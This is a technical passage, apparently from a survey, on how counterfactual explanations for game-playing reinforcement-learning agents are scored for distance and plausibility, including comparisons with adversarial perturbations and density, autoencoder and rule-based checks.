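Sparsity is sensitive to noise. A network that redraws a frame rarely reproduces every value exactly, and a value that is off by one level counts as changed. For one Ms Pacman agent, GANterfactual-RL changed 55% of the values, but the average change over the whole frame was 0.005 of the full range. That is about two levels out of 255 for each changed value, so most of the changes were probably invisible. For another agent, sparsity fell from 0.73 to 0.50 when Huber and colleagues skipped cleaning the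 recordings, while proximity stayed about the same, so the extra changes must have been faint. Counting only changes above some visible threshold would reduce the problem, but the threshold would also have to be reported.

### When the two scores disagree

In the roundabout driving task, Samadi and colleagues' two scores give opposite results. The table also includes LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look by comparing the features an image-recognition network extracts from them. Lower is better in all three columns.

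| Agent | Method | Average change | Pixels changed | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | GANterfactual-RL | 0.014 | 100% | 0.150 |
| DQN | SAFE-RL | 0.892 | 48% | 0.017 |
| PPO | GANterfactual-RL | 0.006 | 100% | 0.103 |
| PPO | SAFE-RL | 0.705 | 45% | 0.008 |
| A2C | GANterfactual-RL | 0.073 | 100% | 0.362 |
| A2C | SAFE-RL | 0.788 | 48% | 0.045 |

The reported figures for GANterfactual-RL are doubtful. They imply that it changes every pixel by a tiny amount, while SAFE-RL changes about half of them by much more, so L1 and L0 would rank the two methods in opposite order. But if pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, a changed pixel differs by at least 1, so the average change cannot be 0.014 when every pixel has changed. That average also doesn't fit Samadi and colleagues' description of GANterfactual-RL's roundabout frames, in which some vehicles fade out, another moves off the road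 and an unrealistic one is added. In a frame of 448 by 448 pixels, an average change of 0.014 levels is equivalent to only about 11 pixels going from black to white.

The most likely explanation is that these three averages are on a scale from 0 to 1 and the rest of the table is on a scale from 0 to 255. GANterfactual-RL's averages in the other four environments lie between 0.9 and 5.7, so they can't all be on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the three roundabout figures by 255 gives 3.6, 1.5 and 18.6. SAFE-RL would then have the smaller change for all three agents, which agrees with LPIPS and the count of changed pixels.

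Such mismatches have happened elsewhere. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) scored the same edited images of handwritten digits twice, once with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and once from 0 to 1. The same method ranked best on both scales, but on one measure of realism, comparing scores across the scales would have put a worse method ahead of it. They also found two published papers whose scores on that measure differ about tenfold, and attribute part of the gap to this difference in scale.

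### Objects and latent vectors

A person comparing two frames of Pac-Man notices that a ghost has gone, not that 100 pixels are darker. An object-level distance would follow this description by counting the objects that an edit adds, removes or alters:

$$d_{\text{obj}}(s, s') = N_{\text{added}} + N_{\text{removed}} + N_{\text{altered}}$$

A large ghost and a small ball then count equally, and faint background noise is not counted. On the grid, candidate C changes two features but only one object, the dragon, so it ties with A and B. Keane and colleagues similarly say that, for image classifiers, the features worth counting may be regions or learned concepts instead of raw inputs.

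This distance needs a list of objects for both states. The JAXtari games of Delfosse and colleagues can supply one for a state held in the simulator, but a generated frame has none, so a separate program would have to recognise its objects. That program can fail on strange frames, such as a Pong example from Samadi and colleagues in which CSE drew two paddles, faded the ball and changed the score from 7–0 to 7–1. The count also depends on how the program matches objects between states. If a ball disappears from one place and another appears elsewhere, this could count as one moved object or two changes. The count doesn't include how far an object has moved, so a second term would have to measure that.

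Another option is to measure the distance between the latent vectors that an encoder $E$ produces for the two states:

$$d_z(s, s') = \lVert E(s) - E(s') \rVert_2^2$$

The first term in Olson and colleagues' search has this form, with an encoder that takes the agent's own internal representation as input. The agent's action depends on the picture only through that representation, so an edit that changes the action must also change the representation, even if the edit is invisible in the picture. The advantage is that an invisible edit does not automatically count as closer than the removal of an object, as it would if distance were measured in pixels.

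Latent units, however, have no fixed meaning. If one multiplied every latent number by ten and adjusted the decoder to match, the squared distance would grow a hundredfold while the pictures stayed the same. Latent distances can guide a search within one trained model, but they are not comparable across methods that use different encoders. They are also a poor guide to what a viewer will notice, as Olson and colleagues found when their nearest latent points produced almost no visible change.

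### The same recipe as an attack

Searching for the nearest state with a different action is also a way to generate adversarial perturbations, as Wachter and colleagues noticed with their own procedure. Freiesleben points out that both problems involve finding an input that is close to the original and brings the model's output close to a desired one. Neither condition requires the edit to involve a wall, a ghost or anything else a person would name.

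Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, showed how small such an edit can be for game-playing agents. They attacked agents for four Atari games, trained with three different algorithms. Their method calculates, for each input pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would reduce the agent's preference for its favourite action, and then shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction:

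$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_s J(\theta, s, y)\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is the perturbation, $\theta$ represents the network's weights, $y$ represents the action the network rates highest, and $J$ is a loss that grows as the network moves away from that action. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ set to 0.001, the attack often cut the agent's score by half or more. A shift of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level out of 255, so rounding removes it when the image is saved in the usual 8-bit format.

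By Huber and colleagues' formula, this perturbation has a proximity of at least 0.999, which is better than every average they report for either generator. Its sparsity is close to 0 because it shifts nearly every pixel. But a second version of the attack does well on both metrics by concentrating the same total change on the few pixels with the most influence. Each input holds four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values, so the total is enough to turn about 28 of them from black to white, which would make proximity and sparsity both about 0.999. For the same $\epsilon$, this version caused the largest drops in the agent's score.

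In Pong, the second version drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent lost the point. This closely resembles one of SAFE-RL's explanations, in which a new ball nearer the agent's paddle changes the action from "down" to "up". Huang and colleagues present their edit as an attack, while Samadi and colleagues present theirs as a meaningful counterfactual. Both edits suggest that the agent responds to the position of something that looks like a ball, so an edit can be informative even if it is small or intended as an attack.

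According to Freiesleben, pixel searches often end in meaningless edits because realistic images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Realistic images from different categories are usually far apart, and a model has seen no examples between them, so its output there is unreliable. The nearest point with a different output is therefore likely to lie in this gap. States described by a few meaningful features leave less room for such points, but candidate D shows that they can still occur.

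### Where explanations and attacks differ

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They say the two differ in meaning, because people can describe a change in income in words but not a change in thousands of pixel values. They conclude that explaining deep networks will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, make the narrower mathematical claim that popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent under certain conditions, which they identify, and derive upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

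Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing, because an adversarial example must make the model give a wrong answer, whereas a counterfactual may lead to a right or a wrong one. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits that is never wrong has no adversarial examples, but a 9 that closely resembles a given 3 is still a counterfactual for that 3. A lesser difference, according to Freiesleben, is that an explanation needs to be as close as possible to the original, while an attack can work well from slightly further away.

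The first test is harder to apply to an agent because there is no list of right answers for its actions. An explainer with a simulator can compare the returns of the available actions in the counterfactual state to estimate whether the target action is good. On the grid, SHOOT is right in candidates A, B and C. If an invisible edit to the agent's input made it SHOOT at a wall that was still there, the action would be wrong and the edit would count as adversarial. Candidate D has no right answer because the game cannot produce it. Freiesleben accepts that unrealistic inputs may lack one.

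The test also misclassifies some of the most useful explanations. If a self-driving car's agent speeds up when a realistic pedestrian steps into the road, its action is wrong, but a safety tester would want to see that state. A wrong action is a warning sign only when the edit is trivial.

### Checking for trivial edits

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested whether common scores can distinguish trivial edits from real ones. They compared three ways of generating counterfactual images: a plain pixel search like that of Wachter and colleagues, a search guided by an autoencoder, and a network that both classifies and generates images. In one example of turning a handwritten 7 into a 9, an image that still looked like a 7 was about a tenth as far from the original as one that looked like a 9. When the task was to add or remove make-up in photographs of faces, the plain search had an average distance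 of 147 and the generating network 684, although the network's images were more realistic. Scores meant to measure realism did not reliably correct this. Two of them were almost equal for all three methods on the faces, and the plain search scored better than the generating network on a third for the digits.

They propose a simple check, the oracle score: the share of counterfactuals on which a second, separately trained classifier agrees with the first. They assume that a trivial edit exploits quirks of one network and that any competent classifier would recognize a real 9. On the digits, the second classifier agreed on 92 to 93% of the generating network's images and on 48 to 73% of those from the plain search, depending on the pixel scale. On the faces, the gap was much smaller, at 90% against 83%. The generating network was applied to a different classifier from the other two methods,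 so some of the difference may come from the classifiers.

For agents, the equivalent check would use a second agent trained on the same game, but there are two reasons to doubt that it would work as well. First, Huang and colleagues found that perturbations designed for one agent also harmed others trained on the same task, though usually less. Perturbations that changed only a few pixels worked nearly as well in most cases on agents trained with a different algorithm. Agreement between two agents is therefore weak evidence that an edit is meaningful. Second, two competent agents can follow different strategies, such as going around a wall on the grid from above or from below, so disagreement is only weak evidence that an edit is not meaningful.

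Their second proposal, the label variation score, may suit games better. It uses a separate classifier for each property of an image and measures how much each classifier's output changes between the original and the edit:

$$\text{LVS}_l = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} d_{JS}\bigl[\,o_l(x) \,\Vert\, o_l(x')\,\bigr]$$

Here $X$ is the set of test images, $x'$ is the counterfactual for $x$, $o_l$ is the classifier for property $l$, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Adding make-up to a face should change the output for "make-up" and perhaps "lipstick", but not for "smiling". In a game, the properties could be the presence and position of each object. If an edit changed the agent's action but none of these outputs, it would likely be an adversarial perturbation.

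### Whether robust training helps

Developers can train the network to resist trivial edits instead of filtering them out. This method, called adversarial training, adds perturbed inputs to the training data together with the outputs the network should give. If trivial edits no longer change the network's output, the nearest counterfactual may have to be a meaningful one.

There is little evidence for agents. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) compared the smallest perturbations that affect ordinary Atari agents with those that affect adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training did not remove these perturbations, but it concentrated them more at low spatial frequencies, which appear as broad, smooth variations in brightness instead of fine speckle. Such variations are not obviously more meaningful to a player than speckle.

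*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactuals while a classifier is still learning. The classifier learns to resist adversarial examples taken from the early steps of each search, when no feature has moved by more than a small limit. A second penalty pushes the classifier to make the finished counterfactuals resemble real examples of the target category. The adversarial part alone gave mixed but mostly positive results for realism. With both parts, counterfactuals were 6 to 59% closer to real examples in seven of nine datasets, with no significant change in the other two.

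The training also changed what the distance scores mean. In a test that barred changes to certain features, the distance to a valid counterfactual fell on most datasets but rose by 35% on handwritten digits. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute the rise to the ordinary classifier's vulnerability to adversarial edits, which were much smaller than plausible ones. Similarly, a fragile agent could have better proximity scores than a robust one because trivial edits are enough to change its action, so a comparison of explanation methods is only fair if they explain the same agent.

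### What an invisible edit explains

Such edits have a reasonable defence. If an invisible change to the frame makes the agent turn left instead of right, the counterfactual is still true of the agent. According to Freiesleben, Browne and Swift hold that a poor choice of distance may favour less relevant counterfactuals, but that these are still potential explanations. Some adversarial edits may also reveal what a network has learned. Freiesleben cites research which concluded that they exploit patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but that people do not use. If so, removing every such edit from an explanation would hide part of how the network works.

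The defence is strongest for judging how easily the agent's choice can be upset, and much weaker for explaining which parts of the game led to that choice. Huang and colleagues could disrupt the agents in every game and with every training algorithm they tried, so a tiny edit that changes the action probably exists for a great many states. The existence of such an edit therefore does little to distinguish one decision from another. An edit that shifts every pixel by a quarter of a level also doesn't show whether the ghost, the pill or the wall mattered.

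Generators that redraw whole frames are less likely than a direct search in pixels to change the agent's action through imperceptible edits, but they can still do so. Yeh and colleagues report that their latent-space edits were large enough to notice, but still call for stronger safeguards against imperceptible ones. SAFE-RL's generator learns from the agent's own network, so it could learn to add a vehicle that looks like the reason for the new action, along with a faint pattern that actually causes it. A tester can check for this by keeping the new vehicle, restoring every other pixel to its original value, and running the agent again. If the action changes back, the vehicle alone was not enough to change it.

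## Plausibility measured with a learned model of states

Validity and distance metrics can't rule out impossible states, such as a Seaquest frame with two submarines or a wall with the code 1.6. A common remedy is to record many real states, train a model on them, and score each edited state by how well it fits the model. Some of these models estimate a probability density, while others reconstruct the state or compare sets of images. All of them measure resemblance to the recorded states, so the score depends on who was playing during the recording as well as on the edit.

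### Log-likelihood under a density model

The most direct measure is the density $p(s')$, which is high where recorded states are common. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, benchmark 14 counterfactual methods on 18 tables of data and estimate the density with a masked autoregressive flow. The flow takes the features in a fixed order. For each one, a neural network uses the features before it to output an expected value $\mu_i$ and a scale $e^{\alpha_i}$. The number $z_i$ then measures how far the actual value is from the expected one:

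$$z_i = \frac{s'_i - \mu_i}{e^{\alpha_i}}, \qquad \log p(s') = \sum_{i} \Bigl( -\tfrac{1}{2} z_i^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \alpha_i \Bigr)$$

Training adjusts the network to maximize the log-likelihood of the recorded states. A full flow stacks several such layers, each of which processes the previous layer's $z$ values. On the grid, a flow could learn that the cell under the agent is always empty. A state with the agent inside a wall would then have a large $z$ for that cell and a low score.

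Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1 and depends on the units of measurement. Measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres lowers the log-likelihood of every state by log 100, about 4.6. Scores are therefore comparable only within one dataset and one choice of units.

Flows also need continuous numbers, but game states often contain codes. CEL's software handles this by spreading each code over a range of values. The simplest method adds a random fraction to the code, so an empty cell (0) becomes a number from 0 to 1, a tree (1) becomes 1 to 2 and a wall (2) becomes 2 to 3. Candidate D's value of 1.6 then falls in the range for trees, so the flow would score the state as if a tree stood at (3,3), and the meaningless edit would pass.

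*Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024) turns the density into a yes/no test. A counterfactual passes if its density among examples of the wanted category is at least the median density of the training data. About half of the real examples would fail this test, so a state can fail and still be possible. The paper's method, PPCEF, adjusts the original input until the classifier's output changes and the density reaches the threshold.

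With a simple classifier on seven datasets, 99 to 100% of PPCEF's counterfactuals passed, compared with 0 to 39% for the method of Wachter and colleagues. PPCEF's counterfactuals were also further from the originals on some datasets, with an average L1 distance of 8.27 on handwritten digits, compared with 2.47 for the older method. However, the flow that guided PPCEF's search was also used to score the results, so a pass rate near 100% mostly shows that the search worked. The same applies to PPCEF's high log-likelihood in CEL, where a flow of the same type is used both to guide the method and to score the results.

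### Simple and blurred images score highest

Density models can also assign higher likelihood to images unlike their training data than to images that resemble it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 bits per colour value and house numbers averaged 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, and averaging five separately trained flows did not correct this.

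They explain the result with an approximation. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of the training images, $q$ that of the other images, and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ and $\Sigma_q$ their covariances, which describe how much the pixels vary. If the two sets have the same average image $x_0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\bigl\{ \nabla^2_{x_0} \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*}) \bigr\}$$

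For a simplified type of flow, the curvature term $\nabla^2 \log p$ is negative. If the unfamiliar images also vary less than the training images, the product of this term and the difference in variation is positive, so the unfamiliar set receives a higher likelihood. House-number images have roughly the same average as the CIFAR-10 images but vary less. As the formula predicts, Nalisnick and colleagues could raise the likelihood of any image set by fading its images towards grey.

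Diffusion models, a newer type that generates pictures by removing noise in steps, behave similarly. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images to which these models assign the highest likelihood. They found blurred pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images, likelihood and compressed file size had a correlation of 97%, with smaller files having higher likelihood.

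The blurring experiment is the most relevant to counterfactuals because it compares an image with an edited version of itself. If its result also holds for game frames, fading a ghost into the background would raise the score whether or not the edited frame made sense, and a generator trained to maximise likelihood would tend to remove detail. PPCEF's threshold limits this tendency because raising the density further has no benefit once the state passes. In CEL, a higher log-likelihood always counts as better.

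Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* why a model can assign such images a high likelihood and yet never generate them. The chance of generating an image from some region is roughly the density there times the region's volume. Suppose a model puts 99.9% of its probability on a flat square sheet and 0.1% on a separate thread. The thread is as long as the sheet is wide, and both are 10,000 times as long as they are thick. The sheet then has 10,000 times the thread's volume, so the density on the thread is about ten times that on the sheet. Simple images are like the thread because they can vary in fewer ways.

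Their remedy is to estimate the number of directions in which an image can vary while remaining likely, and to accept the image only if both this number and its likelihood are high. This matched or beat the best existing detectors built on the same models. In games, the test might reject real states that are simple, such as a Space Invaders frame with one enemy left, because they have fewer ways to vary than a full screen.

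Another remedy is to reject states whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. Uniform images would then fail, but an odd state with an average likelihood would still pass. There is no agreed explanation to guide the choice of remedy. *Resultant* (2024) describes the underlying reasons as unresolved and lists several competing accounts, including one in which flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels instead of what the image shows.

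### Outlier detectors

An outlier detector looks for states that are isolated from the recorded ones. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded the recordings are around the edited state with how crowded they are around its neighbours:

$$\text{LOF}_k(s') = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(s')} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(s')}$$

$N_k(s')$ contains the $k$ recorded states nearest to $s'$, and $\rho$ is the local density, roughly 1 divided by the average distance to the nearest neighbours. A local outlier factor near 1 means that the density around $s'$ is similar to the density around its neighbours, and a value well above 1 marks an outlier. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features and counts the splits needed to separate a state from the rest. Outliers need fewer splits. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around most of the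 recorded states.

These detectors can disagree completely. On a set of credit applications, PPCEF's counterfactuals all passed the flow's density test and scored as normal under the isolation forest, but their average LOF was about 65 million. Wielopolski and colleagues note that almost all the methods did poorly on LOF on this dataset and one other. A likely cause is duplicate rows. If a neighbour has many exact copies, its own nearest neighbours are at distance zero, so its local density is practically infinite and the LOF ratio becomes enormous. Recordings of games could easily cause the same problem because states recur, so a tester would have to remove duplicates before using LOF.

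Outlier detectors have the advantage that a tester can train them separately from the generator. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) did this for classifiers of time series, such as heartbeats and engine noise. Its generator edits the latent vector of an autoencoder, and three detectors not used in the generator's training score the results. Its isolation-forest scores stayed between 0 and 0.35 on all 13 datasets, where lower is better, while those of competing methods ranged from 0 to 1. However, it made larger total changes than methods that edit the series directly. A competing method that also worked in a latent space had some of the worst scores, so working in a latent space was not enough by itself to produce good ones.

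For images, these detectors have the same weaknesses as the distance they use. A Pong frame without its ball differs from a real frame in only a few pixels, so a LOF score based on pixel distance would barely change. Yeh and colleagues found that one-class SVMs were worse than an autoencoder at identifying unrealistic StarCraft II scenes.

### An autoencoder that guides and grades

Yeh and colleagues measure plausibility with the same autoencoder that generates their counterfactuals. They decode a latent vector $z$ into a state, encode that state again, decode it a second time, and compare the two decoded states with the mixed distance defined earlier:

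$$\text{anom}(z) = \text{odiff}\bigl(\,dec(z),\; dec(enc(dec(z)))\,\bigr)$$

The measure assumes that an autoencoder tends to rebuild an unfamiliar input from familiar elements. If $dec(z)$ contains half a building, the second pass may complete or remove it, which would make the two versions differ. A low score means the second pass changed little.

The same comparison can improve a counterfactual. After a search has changed the outcome, a plausibility step moves the latent vector in the direction that makes the two versions more alike:

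$$z \leftarrow z - \lambda\, \nabla_z \bigl\lVert dec(z) - dec(enc(dec(z))) \bigr\rVert$$

Yeh and colleagues cannot compute the likelihood directly, so they intend repeated passes through the autoencoder as a substitute for increasing it. To check this, they repeatedly passed 1,000 StarCraft scenes and 1,000 randomly generated latent vectors through the autoencoder. A lower bound on the likelihood rose in both cases, mostly on the first pass. However, the bound came from the same autoencoder, so the check shows that the model is consistent with itself but doesn't establish that the scenes became more realistic.

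Yeh and colleagues compared three ways of finding a counterfactual, and the table gives the average anomaly scores for each. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Environment | Nearest recorded state | Search towards a recorded state | Stepwise search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Canniballs | 0.00 | 0.20 | 12.56 |
| StarCraft II | 7.52 | 30.38 | 33.73 |

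Real states scored best in two environments, as they should, but synthetic states scored better than real ones in Cartpole. The decoder produces synthetic states, so they may lack the small details that the autoencoder fails to reproduce in real states. The search towards a recorded state may also have succeeded mainly on the easier queries. Either way, a score that can be better for generated states than for recorded ones does not measure realism alone.

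In StarCraft II, Yeh and colleagues also ran the searches without the plausibility step, and repeated everything with an autoencoder trained only to rebuild observations, not also to predict outcomes. They counted a scene as anomalous if its score exceeded a threshold. Each row covers 600 queries.

| Autoencoder | Search | Average score, without → with the step | Anomalous scenes, without → with the step |
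|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Towards a recorded state | 48.26 → 30.38 | 20 → 4 |
| Joint training | Stepwise | 34.41 → 33.73 | 48 → 46 |
| Rebuilding only | Towards a recorded state | 135.76 → 72.00 | 150 → 69 |
| Rebuilding only | Stepwise | 83.12 → 83.07 | 107 → 107 |

The plausibility step made a large difference to the search towards a recorded state but almost none to the stepwise search, probably because the two searches apply it differently. The stepwise search uses a fixed step size, while the other search tries many sizes and keeps the one with the lowest anomaly score. It therefore selects its results using the same score that is later used to evaluate them. With the rebuilding-only autoencoder, some of the improvement may also come from counting fewer counterfactuals, because the share of valid ones fell from 59% to 44%.

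Joint training appears to help, with fewer anomalous scenes in every comparison. But the score is defined so that each autoencoder's output is scored with that same autoencoder, so the difference may partly reflect how the autoencoders score scenes.

The threshold has an independent basis in hand labels. Yeh and colleagues generated 4,176 scenes by interpolating between pairs of real ones and labelled each for faults such as partly drawn units or two copies of a unique building. They set the threshold on about half of these scenes. On the rest, it agreed with the labels 95% of the time, compared with 66% for calling every scene plausible. This is good evidence that the score detects visible faults in ordinary interpolations, but weaker evidence that it does so in scenes that a search has adjusted to get a low score, because the search may remove whatever raises the score and leave other faults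 in place.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs that lie far from all its training data. The simplest case is a linear autoencoder with one latent number, trained on grid positions where the column always equals the row. It learns the diagonal line and reconstructs (50,50) as accurately as (3,3), although the grid has only five rows. Bouman and Heskes found similar failures in nonlinear autoencoders, on tabular and image data. A high reconstruction error is therefore a useful warning, but a low one does not show that a state is realistic.

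### Discriminators, FID and LPIPS

GANterfactual-RL and SAFE-RL each train a discriminator to spot generated frames, and its output could also serve as a plausibility score. In the original form of this training, with equal numbers of real and generated frames, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^{*}(s) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(s)}{p_{\text{real}}(s) + p_{\text{gen}}(s)}$$

where $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the density of the generator's own frames. The score therefore depends on the generator as well as on the frame. If the generator is perfect, every frame scores 0.5, but a discriminator that has learned nothing gives the same result. SAFE-RL uses a variant whose discriminator outputs an unbounded number, with no fixed value for "realistic". In both cases the discriminator has practised only on its own generator's mistakes, so it may miss faults that another method produces.

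Samadi and colleagues used two other image scores. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a whole set of generated frames with a set of real ones. A network trained on photographs converts every frame into a list of features, and FID compares the average and the covariance of these lists:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\bigl( \Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2} \bigr)$$

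The subscripts $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated, and a lower FID is better. FID is computed over a set of frames, so it cannot identify which frame is unrealistic, and a few impossible frames may have little effect on it. It also does not depend on which query each frame came from.

LPIPS, in contrast, measures how similar each edited frame is to its own query. It therefore belongs with the proximity metrics, although Samadi and colleagues present it as a measure of realism. Returning the query unchanged gives a perfect score of 0. A real frame from another moment of the game scores badly if it looks different from the query, and a frame containing an impossible object can score well if the object is small.

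The results for Space Invaders show how far these scores can diverge. Lower is better in all three columns.

| Agent | Method | Average change | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | CSE | 8.113 | 0.301 | 0.445 |
| DQN | GANterfactual-RL | 1.232 | 0.197 | 4.683 |
| DQN | SAFE-RL | 0.816 | 0.001 | 0.064 |
| PPO | CSE | 5.402 | 0.219 | 0.180 |
| PPO | GANterfactual-RL | 0.929 | 0.179 | 4.991 |
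| PPO | SAFE-RL | 0.602 | 0.209 | 7.129 |
| A2C | CSE | 6.714 | 0.284 | 0.429 |
| A2C | GANterfactual-RL | 1.043 | 0.166 | 4.008 |
| A2C | SAFE-RL | 0.724 | 0.027 | 0.074 |

For the PPO agent on Space Invaders, CSE had by far the best FID, although Samadi and colleagues saw it produce repeated scenes in this game. Repetition should raise FID somewhat, because repeated scenes vary less than real frames. But most Space Invaders frames look alike, so a few realistic stock scenes could still match the real average and covariance quite well. A method can therefore get a good FID with frames that look real but have nothing to do with the query.

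SAFE-RL's score of 7.129 may reflect a real fault. It is about 100 times SAFE-RL's score for the other two agents, and LPIPS, which is also based on features, was much worse than for them too. Yet the average pixel change was the smallest in the table. The generator may have added a faint texture over the frame, which would alter the features without changing the pixel values much.

FID can also miss obvious errors. CSE had the best FID of the three methods for the DQN agent in Pong, at 0.178, even though it drew the frame with two paddles and a faded ball for that same agent. Across the fifteen combinations of agent and environment, SAFE-RL had the best FID in eight, CSE in six and GANterfactual-RL in one. Samadi and colleagues themselves describe SAFE-RL's improvement on these image scores as marginal.

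### Density under whose behaviour

Because the recordings come from an agent's own play, how common a state is in them depends on the policy. For episodes of $T$ steps, the visitation distribution of a policy $\pi$ is

$$d^{\pi}(s) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Yeh and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of the trained agent in each environment, about 137,000 to 213,000 frames, and trained the autoencoder on 95% of the frames. Their anomaly score therefore measures how familiar a state is from that agent's play. They make a similar point, citing research that found likelihoods from deep networks reflect how familiar a model is with the features of a scene.

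A model learned from recordings of an agent measures how familiar a state is, which can differ from whether the state is possible. On the grid, the agent can get around the wall in five moves to either (4,3) or (5,4), and it can shoot the dragon from both. If the trained agent always ends at (5,4), the recordings never contain candidate B, which puts it at (4,3). A model of those recordings may rate B as implausible, although the agent could walk there at any time. Similarly, if a self-driving car always brakes early, its recordings would contain no scene with a pedestrian one metre ahead, though a safety tester would particularly want to examine that scene. The model can also make the opposite error and rate an odd state as highly plausible because the agent is often in it. If an agent spends half its time pushing against a wall, the model would rate that as the most plausible state in the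 game.

One response is to record several players, such as earlier versions of the agent, agents trained differently, people, or a program that acts at random. If player $j$ supplies a share $w_j$ of the frames, then

$$d_{\text{mix}}(s) = \sum_j w_j\, d^{\pi_j}(s) \;\geq\; w_j\, d^{\pi_j}(s)$$

A state that is common for any one player therefore keeps a reasonable score. For example, if a fifth of the frames come from a random player, an ideal model's log-likelihood for a state is at most log 5 (about 1.6) lower than it would be if all the frames came from that player. The share of frames from each player is still a choice, and it changes what the score means. Recordings of the trained agent alone are suited to judging what a user is likely to see in normal operation, while broader recordings are better for finding out how the agent would act in situations it usually avoids.

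CEL raises a related choice, because it fits a separate density for each category that the classifier predicts. The equivalent for an agent is the density of states in which it takes the target action. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, Bayes' rule gives, for any valid counterfactual,

$$p(s' \mid a') = \frac{p(s')}{P(a')}$$

where $P(a')$ is the share of recorded states in which the agent takes $a'$. Among valid counterfactuals for one target action, the order is the same as with the ordinary density. Between actions, the scores shift: if the agent shoots in 1% of states and goes UP in 50%, an equally common state scores 50 times higher as a counterfactual for SHOOT. A paper that averages over target actions therefore has to report which density it used.

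### The coin at the end of the level

More varied players cannot supply states that the training levels never contain. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe a case where such states matter in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps from the left of a level towards a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level fitted the rewards equally well. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end.

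Moving the coin is a small edit that separates the two goals, so it is a very useful counterfactual test. It also creates a state that no player could have reached in the training levels, so a density-based filter could reject the test because the coin is in an unfamiliar place. This is an inference from how the measures work, not a result that Langosco and colleagues report. An autoencoder trained on the same levels might erase the coin or redraw it at the end of the level. A plausibility step like the one in Yeh and colleagues' method could then push the edited state back towards one where the two goals are indistinguishable.

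The outcome would depend on the model. A density over object positions would probably reject the moved coin, since the coin's position never varied in training. A density over pixels might accept it, because the coin covers few pixels and image likelihoods depend heavily on simple local patterns. Those patterns don't determine whether a coin can be there, so the same model might also accept a coin embedded in solid ground. An explainer who uses low density only to label a state "unlike the training levels" can still show it to a user, whereas a filter would discard it. Whether the game permits a coin in that place can be checked separately against the game's rules.

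## Plausibility checked by game rules and simulator edits

A tester can write rules for what makes a state legal and check each edited state against them, instead of learning a plausibility score from recordings. For example, a CoinRun level with a moved coin would pass if the coin is in open space and fail if it is inside solid ground. The result would not depend on how often either placement appears in the recordings.

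Given $m$ conditions and $N$ counterfactual states, the tester counts the conditions that each state breaks and reports the share of states that break none:

$$V(s') = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\,s' \text{ breaks condition } k\,], \qquad \text{Plausibility} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,V(s'_i) = 0\,]$$

On the grid, the conditions might require that every coordinate is a whole number from 1 to 5, that every cell code is 0, 1 or 2, and that the agent never shares a cell with an obstacle or the dragon. Candidates A, B and C pass. Candidate D fails because 1.6 is not a valid cell code, and the tester can see which condition it broke.

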